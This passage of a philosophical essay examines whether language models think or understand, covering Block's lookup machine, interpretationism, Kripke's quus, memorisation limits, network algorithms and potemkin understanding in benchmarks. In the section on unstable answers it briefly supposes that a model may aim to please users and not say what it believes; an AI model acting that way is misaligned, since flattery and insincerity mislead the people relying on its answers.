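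Block therefore removes the judges and requires only that the system respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type. He grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensibly" without mentioning intelligence. He also replaces "disposition" with "capacity", because a paralysed person, or a clever one who has decided to act stupid, isn't disposed to give sensible answers but still has the capacity to. He ends up defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible series of verbal responses to any series of verbal stimuli.

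This version survives the usual objections to behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing more than tendencies to behave. One objection is that an actor can pretend to be in pain, so pain must be more than the behaviour. But it is much harder to see how an unintelligent thing could perfectly pretend to be intelligent.

Block then describes a machine that does. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large, well-funded team writing down every one in which at least one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the answers consistent, the team might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

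When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types the fourth sentence. It continues like this for an hour.

The machine has a sensible reply to anything anyone types, so it meets the definition. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Ryle's test of the marksman would not expose it either, because the team has already prepared replies for every variation a tester could try.

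Block denies that he has given "intelligent" a new meaning that includes what goes on inside. He gives the case of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but is copying each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. Once we know this, we stop crediting Jones with the chess, though we haven't changed what we mean by "intelligent". Our ordinary concept already allows that performance can mislead when it only comes from someone else's intelligence.

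Another worry is that psychologism would make us deny intelligence to anything built differently from ourselves. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as we do, but turn out to process information quite differently. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. Psychologism doesn't commit us to that, because it rules out at least one kind of processing without requiring any particular kind.

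Block's example is convincing, but its main weakness is that he can't say what the machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" that may have to do with general principles for learning and solving problems. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it would make paper clips alive, which doesn't require a theory of life. But the comparison only helps with clear cases, and a language model isn't one. Critics also question whether a machine with so many stored conversations could physically exist, though Block needs it only as a counterexample to a definition.

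Block's argument does not show that language models are unintelligent. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to do so is limited and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, so they do not only repeat what they have stored. Block also thought that a machine's intelligence would be its own, not its makers', if they had given it general ways to learn and solve problems. So a follower of Block would change their verdict on a model if research on its workings revealed general procedures like these, or something closer to Jones's method. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" falls somewhere between the two, and Block's argument doesn't settle how to classify it.

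### Interpretationism

Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best-known defenders of interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and other mental states if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. Nobody can predict its next move by studying its circuits, and few people could predict it from the program. But anyone who plays chess can often predict it by assuming the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett held that if this strategy works reliably, and nothing simpler works as well, there is no further fact about whether the system really has beliefs.

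On this view, we have to attribute beliefs and desires together. If someone picks up an umbrella, her belief that it will rain explains this only if we also suppose that she wants to stay dry. Davidson added that an interpreter has to assume that a speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, since otherwise the interpreter couldn't work out what the speaker's words meant. But he did not think that typed conversation was enough, because an interpreter also needs to see how the speaker's words connect with things around the speaker.

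Interpretationism seems to imply that Block's machine has beliefs, since its replies make sense as those of an opinionated aunt. An interpretationist could accept this, or reply that the machine doesn't test the view because it could never exist. Neither answer would satisfy Block, who thought we know enough about how the machine works to see that it has no opinions.

Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to explain how a language model could refer to something with a name it made up. They had argued that a model's words can refer to things because people used the same words in its training text. But a model can also draw a picture out of keyboard characters and invent a name for part of the picture, and it cannot have copied that reference from anyone. According to Millière and Buckner, they suggest that the model may have intended the name to refer to that part, if attributing such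 intentions best explains its behaviour.

### Whether ordinary descriptions are literally true

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the boldest case for the models, arguing that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" with beliefs, desires and an understanding of language (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026). They start from what most users would readily say, that when you ask ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and answers it.

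The next step relies on holism, the idea that mental states come in networks. Answering a question, rather than making a noise that happens to fit it, requires understanding the question, having a view about the answer and intending to give it. If we are justified in saying that ChatGPT answers questions, we are also justified in attributing these mental states to it. Cappelen and Dever say that this does not presuppose functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causal roles.

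Cappelen and Dever reject two ways of reading "ChatGPT understood my question" as non-literal, like the remark that a car doesn't want to start. One is that it's loose talk, as when someone says that it's three o'clock at two minutes past. The other is that it's a kind of pretence. They reject both partly because of when speakers take their words back. If you press somebody about the time, they will usually admit that it isn't exactly three, but someone who has just got a useful answer from ChatGPT may see nothing to correct.

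Cappelen and Dever also think that much scepticism about language models rests on two fallacies. The first, which is close to the redescription fallacy, is to conclude that a model is only an autocomplete system because it is an autocomplete system. Michael Jordan was a basketball player, but he wasn't only a basketball player. The second is to treat poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. Children make things up and walk away in the middle of conversations, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans can't have minds because we don't remember what happened 742 days ago.

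A few strange mistakes prove very little, but some failures are evidence about which capacity produced the successes. If a pupil gets every sum in the textbook right and every sum from elsewhere wrong, we should suspect that she has seen the answers, even though she obviously has a mind. Scepticism about whether models reason often rests on failures of this kind.

The starting point is also less secure than it looks. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions, and Weizenbaum's secretary might have said that his program understood her. Cappelen and Dever could reply that anyone who talked to the program for longer would change their mind, but that this wouldn't happen with ChatGPT. That is a good reply, but it means the first impression needs to be checked by a longer conversation, and Block's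 machine would pass that check until its stored conversations ran out.

Cappelen and Dever argue that studies of a model's internals can't help us discover its mental states, so such studies would not change their view. Their case would weaken if ordinary users stopped saying that the models answer questions after longer experience with them, or if describing the models that way turned out to be a poor way to predict what they do next.

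### Beliefs, desires and unstable answers

A more cautious approach is to check whether language models meet the conditions set by existing theories of belief and desire. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask first whether the models represent the world and then whether they are disposed to act on those representations.

Goldstein and Levinstein answer the first question with a fairly confident yes. Different philosophers have required that a representation carry information about something, affect what the system does, take part in sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or owe its role to a process like natural selection. The two think there is evidence for all five conditions, with training taking the place of evolution. In one of their examples, researchers read the position on the board from the internal activity of a model that had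 learned the game Othello only from lists of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a system can meet these conditions to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of them slightly.

An organism could carry a great deal of information about the world and still behave too haphazardly to count as wanting anything. Some evidence that language models behave less haphazardly comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. After GPT-4 had played the proposer, it asked for a smaller share as the responder. Stronger evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models with tools such as editors and file systems. They can break a large task into parts, run tests, and change their plan when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants the program to work and believes that the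 fault is in a certain file.

Two reasons for doubt don't seem decisive. The agent's goal usually comes from the user's instructions, but an employee's goals at work often come from somebody else too. Many agents also begin each session with no memory of the last, but a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability. A small change in the wording of a request can change how a model behaves, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one set of aims. They offer two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. The second is that the model may have a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes.

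The second reply is risky, because almost any inconsistency could be explained as an attempt to please someone. To make it testable, an investigator would have to predict which answers the model would give to which users. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a related experiment, testing whether a model keeps its strategy in a game when the game is presented differently. If it does, interpretationists will have a better reason to attribute goals to the model. If it doesn't, they could defend at most the short-lived agents of the first reply.

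Instability matters less directly on the rival view, representationalism, which the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended. On this view, believing that it is raining means having an internal state that represents rain and plays the right part in one's thinking and action. Investigators could therefore learn whether a model has beliefs by tracing what its representations do. Goldstein and Levinstein expect this to become easier as research advances, because researchers can inspect every part of a language model but far less of a brain. If the representations guided behaviour in one conversation and played no part in the next, representationalists would have the same problem as interpretationists.

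David Chalmers has proposed a middle course, which Millière and Buckner describe as looking inside AI systems for "generalized propositional attitudes". A propositional attitude is a state such as believing or hoping that something is the case. The generalised kind would play a similar part in explaining a system but leave out features peculiar to human belief and desire. For example, a navigation program might in this sense take a bridge to be closed and aim to avoid it, whether or not it has a mind. Researchers could therefore gather evidence for or against a particular attitude in a particular system without first settling the dispute about minds. This would not establish whether the program *really* believes that the bridge is closed, but part of Chalmers's suggestion is that we can explain a good deal without knowing.

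### Whether a thinker has to be rational

Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue the other side in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*. Their first premise is that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. Their second is that thinkers are rational by nature. If ChatGPT did think, it would be both rational and not rational, so it doesn't think.

The second premise resembles Davidson's claim that we can interpret a speaker only by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and right. This idea supports both sides, because interpretationists will credit a model with beliefs if they find that its answers make good sense, but should agree with Stoljar and Zhang if they find them too erratic. People often ignore evidence too, so the premise can't set too high a standard. A defender has to explain how ChatGPT's failures differ from ordinary human ones, and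 Cappelen and Dever doubt that anyone can do this without a standard that some people would fail.

The first premise depends on what counts as a model's evidence and on facts about the models, which have been changing. Models do adjust to new information within a conversation, even though the strengths of their connections normally stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a study in which GPT-2, an early model, used examples in its prompt roughly in line with Bayes' rule and improved when given more of them. If a model weighed new evidence well on a wide range of subjects, and kept doing so when a user pressed it to say something else, the first premise of Stoljar and Zhang's argument would no longer hold.

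In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject the argument for a different reason. They suggest there may be thinkers to which rationality does not apply at all. The thoughts of such a mind would follow one another purely by association, as when the smell of sunscreen makes someone think of the sea. They hold that if language models think, they probably think this way.

On most philosophical accounts of reasoning, a mind of that kind would think without ever reasoning. Its thinking would typically be like that of Boghossian's depressive, whose thoughts of fun set off thoughts of suffering. Gottlieb and colleagues would therefore have reason to reconsider if researchers found that a model drew its conclusions by a general procedure such as modus ponens.

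## What can a finite test reveal about the process behind the answers?

Whether a model draws its conclusions by a general procedure depends on the process behind its answers. Many different processes could produce the same finite set of answers, but a tester who sees only those answers can still rule some processes out, mainly by working out which would be too big to exist.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave the standard example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has done plenty of sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a function that Kripke calls "quus":

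*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are below 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum she did before today fits quus exactly as well as it fits addition, so her past answers can't prove the sceptic wrong. Kripke asked what makes it true that she meant addition. A tester has a more modest problem and can ask her for 68 + 57. But the threshold of 57 is arbitrary. When she answers 125, the sceptic can move it above the largest number anyone has asked her about, and can do so again after any finite number of further questions.

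Kripke argues that even what she *would* say if asked doesn't settle which function she is computing, because she would say nothing about numbers too long to read in a lifetime and would get some ordinary sums wrong. To set those mistakes aside, we must already know which function she is trying to compute. He makes the same point about calculating machines. A real machine is finite and can break down, and only someone who knows what it was supposed to compute can say when it has broken down.

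Hardly anyone would take quus seriously as a hypothesis about a person, because people don't learn such odd functions at school. That is a good reason, but it comes from what we know about people, not from their answers. We know less about what neural networks learn, and a network trained mostly on short sums might well do something different with long ones.

### Moore's black boxes

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states, in which each input moves the machine from one state to another by fixed rules. An experimenter can choose the inputs and read the outputs but can't look inside the machine. Moore proved that for any such machine, and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same outputs but would behave differently in some further experiment.

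Suppose a box has one button and one lamp, and the lamp flashes each time an experimenter presses the button, 1,000 times in a row. The box may flash at every press, or it may count the presses and stop flashing after the thousandth. To count that far, it needs more than 1,000 states. If the experimenter knows that the box has at most ten, then ten presses are enough to show that the lamp will always flash, because by then the box must have returned to an earlier state and can only repeat the same loop.

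Moore showed that a limit on the number of states also helps with more complicated machines. If the machine can get from any of its states to any other, an experimenter can learn from a long enough experiment how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. The experimenter still won't know how the machine is built, since two machines with different wiring can always give the same outputs for the same inputs.

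The limit has to be fairly tight to be useful. A program for quus is only a line longer than a program for addition, so knowing that a program is short would not rule out quus. The experiment also has to be short enough to carry out. If we count every text a language model can read as a separate state, as Højer does, a model that reads up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^5,000 states, which is a finite number but too large for anyone to finish the experiment.

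### Mimicry and response times

Psychologists met the same difficulty in the 1970s while arguing about mental images. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time people took rose steadily with the angle between the two views, as if they were turning a picture in their heads at a constant speed. Other psychologists thought the mind stores descriptions rather than pictures.

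John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour could not settle which form of mental representation, and which process working on it, produced the behaviour. Suppose one theory has a process *T* that works on pictures, and *f* translates each picture into a description without losing anything. A rival theory can hold that the mind works on descriptions, using the process *T\** = *f T f*⁻¹, which translates a description back into a picture, applies *T*, and translates the result into a description. The two theories predict the same responses. In the same way, a calculator could store numbers as Roman numerals, convert them to ordinary ones to add them, and convert the answer back.

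The extra translation would take time, but Anderson thought that a rival model could usually match the response times too, for example by using faster steps. He concluded that psychologists could not decide between pictures and descriptions without decisive physiological evidence.

Zenon Pylyshyn replied the following year that this kind of mimicry is too easy. The rival theory works only because it contains the original theory, and its times are right only because the theorist has adjusted them to fit. In a good explanation, he argued, the times follow from a fixed set of basic operations that the theorist can't alter for each new task.

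Pylyshyn wanted a model of the mind to meet a standard he called strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Response times are evidence about strong equivalence, because two systems that go through the same steps should slow down on the same problems. Someone who adds column by column will take longer over longer numbers, while someone who looks up the answer may not.

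Pylyshyn did not think that response times were decisive evidence of the process behind an answer. When people imagine looking from one place on a map to another, they take longer if the places are further apart. They might be scanning an inner picture, or they might just know that longer journeys take longer and be simulating the delay.

Response times are less useful with language models, because a standard model does about the same amount of computation for each token however hard the question is. The speed of a one-token answer therefore reveals almost nothing. The pattern of a model's errors, or of its confidence in different answers, is a closer counterpart to the response times Pylyshyn had in mind.

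### Tables too large to exist

The simplest alternative to any procedure is a look-up table, which can give the same answer as the procedure to every question in the table. Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, shows how quickly such a table grows by replacing Searle's Chinese room with a "summation room". The person inside can't add, but receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and uses a book to find a number to pass back, which is always the correct sum.

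Levesque's Book A lists the sum of every possible list of twenty numbers. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The first number on a list gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and the last leads to the sum. Someone who uses this book is plainly not adding. But the book would need 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. A book with 10^20 entries, about the most he thought anyone could build, would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

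Book B is a pamphlet with a table for adding two single digits and instructions for working through the columns from right to left and carrying. Levesque argues that anyone who memorised it would have learned to add, even if they had never heard of addition and didn't know that the symbols were numbers. He concludes that once a table of complete sums is too big, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together, and that we would call any general way of doing this "addition".

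This argument is convincing in ruling out the table, but less convincing in claiming that the method must be general. Book B would still be a pamphlet if it had one more line instructing the reader to answer 5 for one particular list, and a tester would almost certainly never come across that list. Levesque also argues that if nobody can fake sums with a table, nobody can fake an unrestricted conversation in Chinese. That holds for faking it with a table, but while we know roughly what the other ways of adding are, we don't know the other ways of holding a conversation, so the argument doesn't show that all of them involve understanding.

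Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how long a machine that stores all its replies, like the one Block imagined, could keep up a conversation. He assumes that the machine fills the observable universe and stores one bit in each region of the smallest volume that physics allows. That gives about 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200.

Each extra bit of unpredictability in what the interrogator says doubles the number of conversations the machine has to store. The machine can therefore cover only about log₂(10^200), or roughly 670 bits, of conversation. English carries about one bit per character, so this is about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1,000, the machine would still fail within five minutes.

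A machine that size would also be far too slow, because signals would take billions of years to cross it. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, allows for this and gets a limit of about 27 seconds. For a machine with a radius of one mile and a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit is under six seconds.

Shieber defends the test as evidence of intelligence. He accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, so he doesn't defend the definition of intelligence that Block attacked. But in our universe, a system that can hold a sensible conversation on any subject for a few minutes is not reading its replies from a complete list.

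The tester also has to infer from a few good conversations that the system could manage the others. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If less than half the board is red, the chance that 75 of 100 darts land on red is under 1 in 500, and the chance that 750 of 1,000 do is about 1 in 10^27. So a random sample can show that a system would succeed on most of a very large set of questions, even though almost none of them will ever be asked.

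The sample has to be random. Ten-digit numbers are easy to sample randomly, and such a test would immediately distinguish quus from addition, because almost every number in it would be above 57. Nobody knows how to draw a random sample of possible conversations, and the questions in most benchmarks aren't a random sample of anything in particular. A high success rate is also compatible with rare exceptions, like the altered line in Book B.

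### McDermott's defence of the table

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, estimates that a table for an hour of typed conversation would need about 10^17,500 entries. He also notes that a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the table would have to store how long to wait before each character of its reply. A table could therefore match a person's response times as well as their words. A tester outside the room would not know that the delays were stored, though Pylyshyn could answer that stored delays explain nothing.

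McDermott's main argument is that even this table might have a mind. He first asks where it could have come from. If a huge team of actors had imagined every conversation and written the replies, an interrogator would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay, and the table would not be a fair entrant. He allows that the table could conceivably have arisen by chance, but the only plausible source he finds is a working computer model of a person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

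Compilers, which turn a programmer's code into something a computer can run, often rewrite a program to make it faster without changing what it does. One standard method is to replace a loop with the steps it would go through. McDermott shows that if a compiler kept rewriting the model of Aunt Bertha in this way, allowing for every possible hour of conversation, it would produce the table, in the form of a vast tree of instructions like "if the interrogator types this, reply with that". He can find no point in the rewriting at which the program stops being intelligent, so he concludes that if the model had mental states, the table has them too.

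The argument shows that "it's only a table" leaves out how the entries got there. But small changes can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. To fill in the replies, the compiler would have to work out what the model would say in every possible conversation. A critic could say that any thinking happened during that work, as it did with the actors, and that the finished table only records it.

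### How much a language model can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the limit on storage in small language models by training them on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each token came from a list of 2,048, so it takes 11 bits to specify, and a model that has learned to predict it with certainty must contain those 11 bits. As the researchers added more strings, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, mainly the strengths of its connections). Doubling the number of binary digits in each parameter hardly raised the limit.

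Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth as much. Text can't be compressed nearly that much, so the model can't be a copy of its training text, though it may contain many passages from it.

The same figures give a version of Levesque's argument for real systems. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) relates size to factual knowledge in models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, and puts the storage of such models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, the largest could hold 6.4 trillion bits. A list of the sums of all pairs of numbers with up to six digits would take about 10 trillion bits, even with each pair listed in only one order. Each further digit makes the list about a hundred times longer. If a model of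 this size can add randomly chosen ten-digit numbers without a calculator, it is not looking up the sums.

Morris and colleagues measured storage in models with at most about 20 million parameters, so their figure may not be exactly right for models many thousands of times larger. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so Li estimates them from how many obscure facts the models know. These estimates could be out by a factor of three in either direction. Errors like these would shift the argument by a digit at most.

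Two other limits matter more. A model that can search the web or use a calculator can draw on information that its parameters don't hold. For the same reason, Levesque had to forbid the person in the room to phone a friend. The argument also works only when the tester draws the questions from a set too large to store. A benchmark with a few thousand fixed questions would fit into any modern model many times over.

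A model with enough room to store a set of answers has not necessarily stored them. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they were nearly full and only then began to learn general patterns, which suggests that models generalise when they run out of room. However, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found that some small networks with more than enough room to memorise their training problems solved new problems as soon as they had learned the old ones. They trained the networks on half of all possible division problems in a kind of clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed limit, and tested them on the other half.

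Song and Ye explain this by how quickly networks memorise and generalise. They measured how long networks of each size took to memorise random answers, and how long they took to learn division well enough to solve new problems. Smaller networks learned division faster than they memorised, while larger networks memorised faster and so tended to memorise the training problems first and generalise later. Song and Ye also measured a capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of the figure from Morris and colleagues, so the limit depends a good deal on the network and how it is trained.

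### Different ways to do the same sum

Ruling out a complete table still leaves many possible processes. Levesque describes two more books. Book D works like Book B but takes the digits two at a time, using a table of 100 rows and 100 columns. Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of any two ten-digit numbers, so its user only has to go through the list and keep track of what to carry. Books B, C and D all give the same answers and mix storage with procedure, and Levesque counts all three as addition. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is also a mixture. Even if a test shows that a model has not stored whole solutions, the model may still be piecing together stored parts of them.

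Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that neural networks also differ in this way. They trained small networks to add in clock arithmetic with 59 numbers. On an ordinary clock, which has 12 numbers, 10 + 3 = 1. The networks learned to place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and the researchers described two ways in which the networks then added them.

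In the "clock" method, the network adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. They add up to 390 degrees, a full turn plus 30, so the answer is 1. To do this, a network has to multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs.

In the "pizza" method, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. For every pair that adds up to 1, such as 10 and 3, or 11 and 2, this point lies on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify the line, much like working out which slice of a pizza the point is in. This requires no multiplication. But the method fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, because the halfway point is then the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The networks compensated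 by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

A tester who saw only the final answers could not have told a good clock network from a good pizza network, but the scores a network gives to possible answers before choosing one are more informative. The pizza method, unlike the clock method, gives the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network that lacked the usual means of multiplying its inputs, but not in a standard one. When they restricted the first network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Like Pylyshyn's response times, these scores provide evidence from behaviour beyond whether the answers are right.

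Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this result in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, grouped together all the units working on the same circle, and found the same disc-shaped pattern in the "clock" network as in the "pizza" one. They concluded that both use the same algorithm, and that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also attributes a single abstract algorithm to both, but allows that they differ in the details. These researchers could inspect every connection in networks that only add, and they still disagreed about whether there were two algorithms or one, partly because they described the networks at different levels of detail. This also complicates Pylyshyn's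 standard, because two systems can follow the same algorithm in outline but differ in the operations that carry it out.

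## Do tests made for people measure the same thing in a machine?

Teachers routinely conclude from twenty sums that a pupil can add. They can do this because they know how children get addition wrong. Some forget to carry and others misalign the columns, and a few well-chosen sums will catch both mistakes. Kripke's sceptic would say that the twenty sums also fit many other rules, such as "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, but children don't learn rules like that.

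Exams for adults also rely on knowledge of the people who take them. A University of Sydney article (2026) notes that we can reasonably expect a student who does well on the bar exam to become a competent lawyer, because the exam's designers had human students in mind. Language models now take many of the same exams. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 38 per cent used questions from human exams or other existing sources, and only 32 per cent compared the models' results with a human baseline.

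### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, state the assumption behind such exams precisely. One of their example concepts is the haiku, a poem with three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function *f*: X → {0, 1} that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f*\*. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have, including mistaken ones.

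A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that separates the people who have the concept right from everybody else:

If *f* ∈ Fₕ, and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in S, then *f* = *f*\*.

Suppose the only mistake people make about haikus is to think that the middle line has eight syllables. Then we can test whether someone has the right concept with one question, by asking if a 5-8-5 poem is a haiku. But a machine might have learned to accept all 5-7-5 poems except those that mention snow. It would also reject the 5-8-5 poem, so it would pass the test without having the right concept.

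Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were elaborate façades with nothing behind them. The machine agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone set but not everywhere, and each string it gets wrong is a "potemkin". If Fₗ is the set of interpretations that language models might have, keystones are a valid test for models when Fₗ = Fₕ. (Strictly, it would be enough for Fₗ to contain nothing outside Fₕ.)

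Their best-known example concerns rhyme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a short poem whose other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". "About" would have worked, but GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

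Mancoridis and colleagues' claim that no human would give this combination of answers seems too strong. "Soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", so the model may have matched the wrong pair of lines. A person in a hurry could make the same mistake and admit it as soon as somebody pointed it out.

### How often models failed to use what they could define

The study covered seven models and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. A model that defined a concept correctly also had to classify examples, generate an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it. The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for generating and editing.

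For the first figure, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 1 means chance, because a model that guesses will get half the classifications wrong. The models got just over a quarter wrong. The other two figures need no conversion.

Some of the generation tasks required much more than using the concept. A model might have to write a paradox that contained the word "gravity" and no adjectives, or invent a game in which every payoff was a different number. Gemini-2.0 failed every game-theory item it had to generate, but only about a sixth of the literary ones. Claude-3.5 made no mistakes in generating or editing examples of psychological biases. If these models simply lacked the ability to use concepts they could define, we would not expect the results to depend so heavily on the task.

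To address the objection that a definition alone is too easy a keystone, Mancoridis and colleagues also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, then checked whether it got ten more right. The extra requirement helped only modestly. However, ten in a row is a strict standard, since a model that was right 95 per cent of the time on each question would meet it only about 60 per cent of the time if its errors were independent.

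A bigger gap is that the study reports no scores for people on the same items. To address the worry that the tasks were too hard, it gives selected examples of mistakes that people who understood the concepts supposedly wouldn't make. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding even in people, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it may only be doing what some students do.

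The post still says that people would probably do better than the models did, and it counts the study as some evidence that models generalise badly. That guess is reasonable, and the case for it is slightly stronger than the post suggests, because the post's table halves all three failure rates when only the classification rate had been doubled.

Another of the study's experiments tested models without comparing them with people. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, classified it as one or the other. GPT-4o's responses were inconsistent about 32 per cent of the time, and those of o3-mini, a reasoning model, under 2 per cent. In a further experiment, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. Claude, for instance, correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers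 were brothers are third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong.

These inconsistencies are real failures, but they don't fit the formal definition well. The definition assumes that a model has one interpretation, which may be wrong. If a model answers the same question differently on different occasions, no single function *f* describes it. We might say that it has no settled concept, or that it has the concept but applies it unreliably.

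### Newer models, and comparisons with people

All the models in that study are now obsolete. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that frontier models classify types of game with "great accuracy". This suggests progress in one of the three subjects, though its items differ from those in the earlier study.

Models can still state something correctly and fail to use it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what a story character thinks or knows with how well they apply that information. For example, a model might say correctly that a shopper doesn't know the crisps in a packet are mouldy, and then predict that she will complain before she has opened it. On one benchmark, accuracy was 21 to 72 percentage points lower on the applied questions. On another, it ranged from 8.5 points lower to slightly higher. Better prompting recovered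 part of the loss, so at least some of the failures reflected performance rather than competence.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as using a concept. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) studies a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the standard solution, a mixed-strategy equilibrium, each player chooses at random with specific probabilities. Claude Haiku 5.5 calculated the equilibrium in all 20 sampled replies but never left the choice to chance. In ten replies it picked the option with the higher probability, and in ten it picked the other option because that would give the two players more in total.

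At the equilibrium, both options have the same expected payoff for the player, so it isn't a mistake to choose one of them for some other reason. The choice looks like a potemkin because the model worked out that it should randomise and then didn't.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) provides good evidence that models and people make different mistakes. Language models were supposed to imitate particular people on tasks that those people had already done. One task was about probability matching. If a light is green 70 per cent of the time and red otherwise, the best strategy is to guess green every time, but people often guess green about 70 per cent of the time. Only 30 per cent of the people in the study chose the best strategy, while all of the models did.

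Fₗ and Fₕ do seem to differ, as Mancoridis and colleagues suspected, but here the difference favours the models. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) likewise finds that a vision model's accuracy and its agreement with people's answers don't always rise together. An exam designed to catch human mistakes may therefore miss a machine's, and many of its questions may test for mistakes the machine never makes.

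### Proposals for better benchmarks

When a task needs a skill that the benchmark isn't supposed to measure, such as producing a certain output format, Bean and colleagues recommend measuring that skill separately and allowing retries. They also recommend phrasing the same question in several ways. Human exams rarely do this, but small changes of wording can affect a language model's answer.

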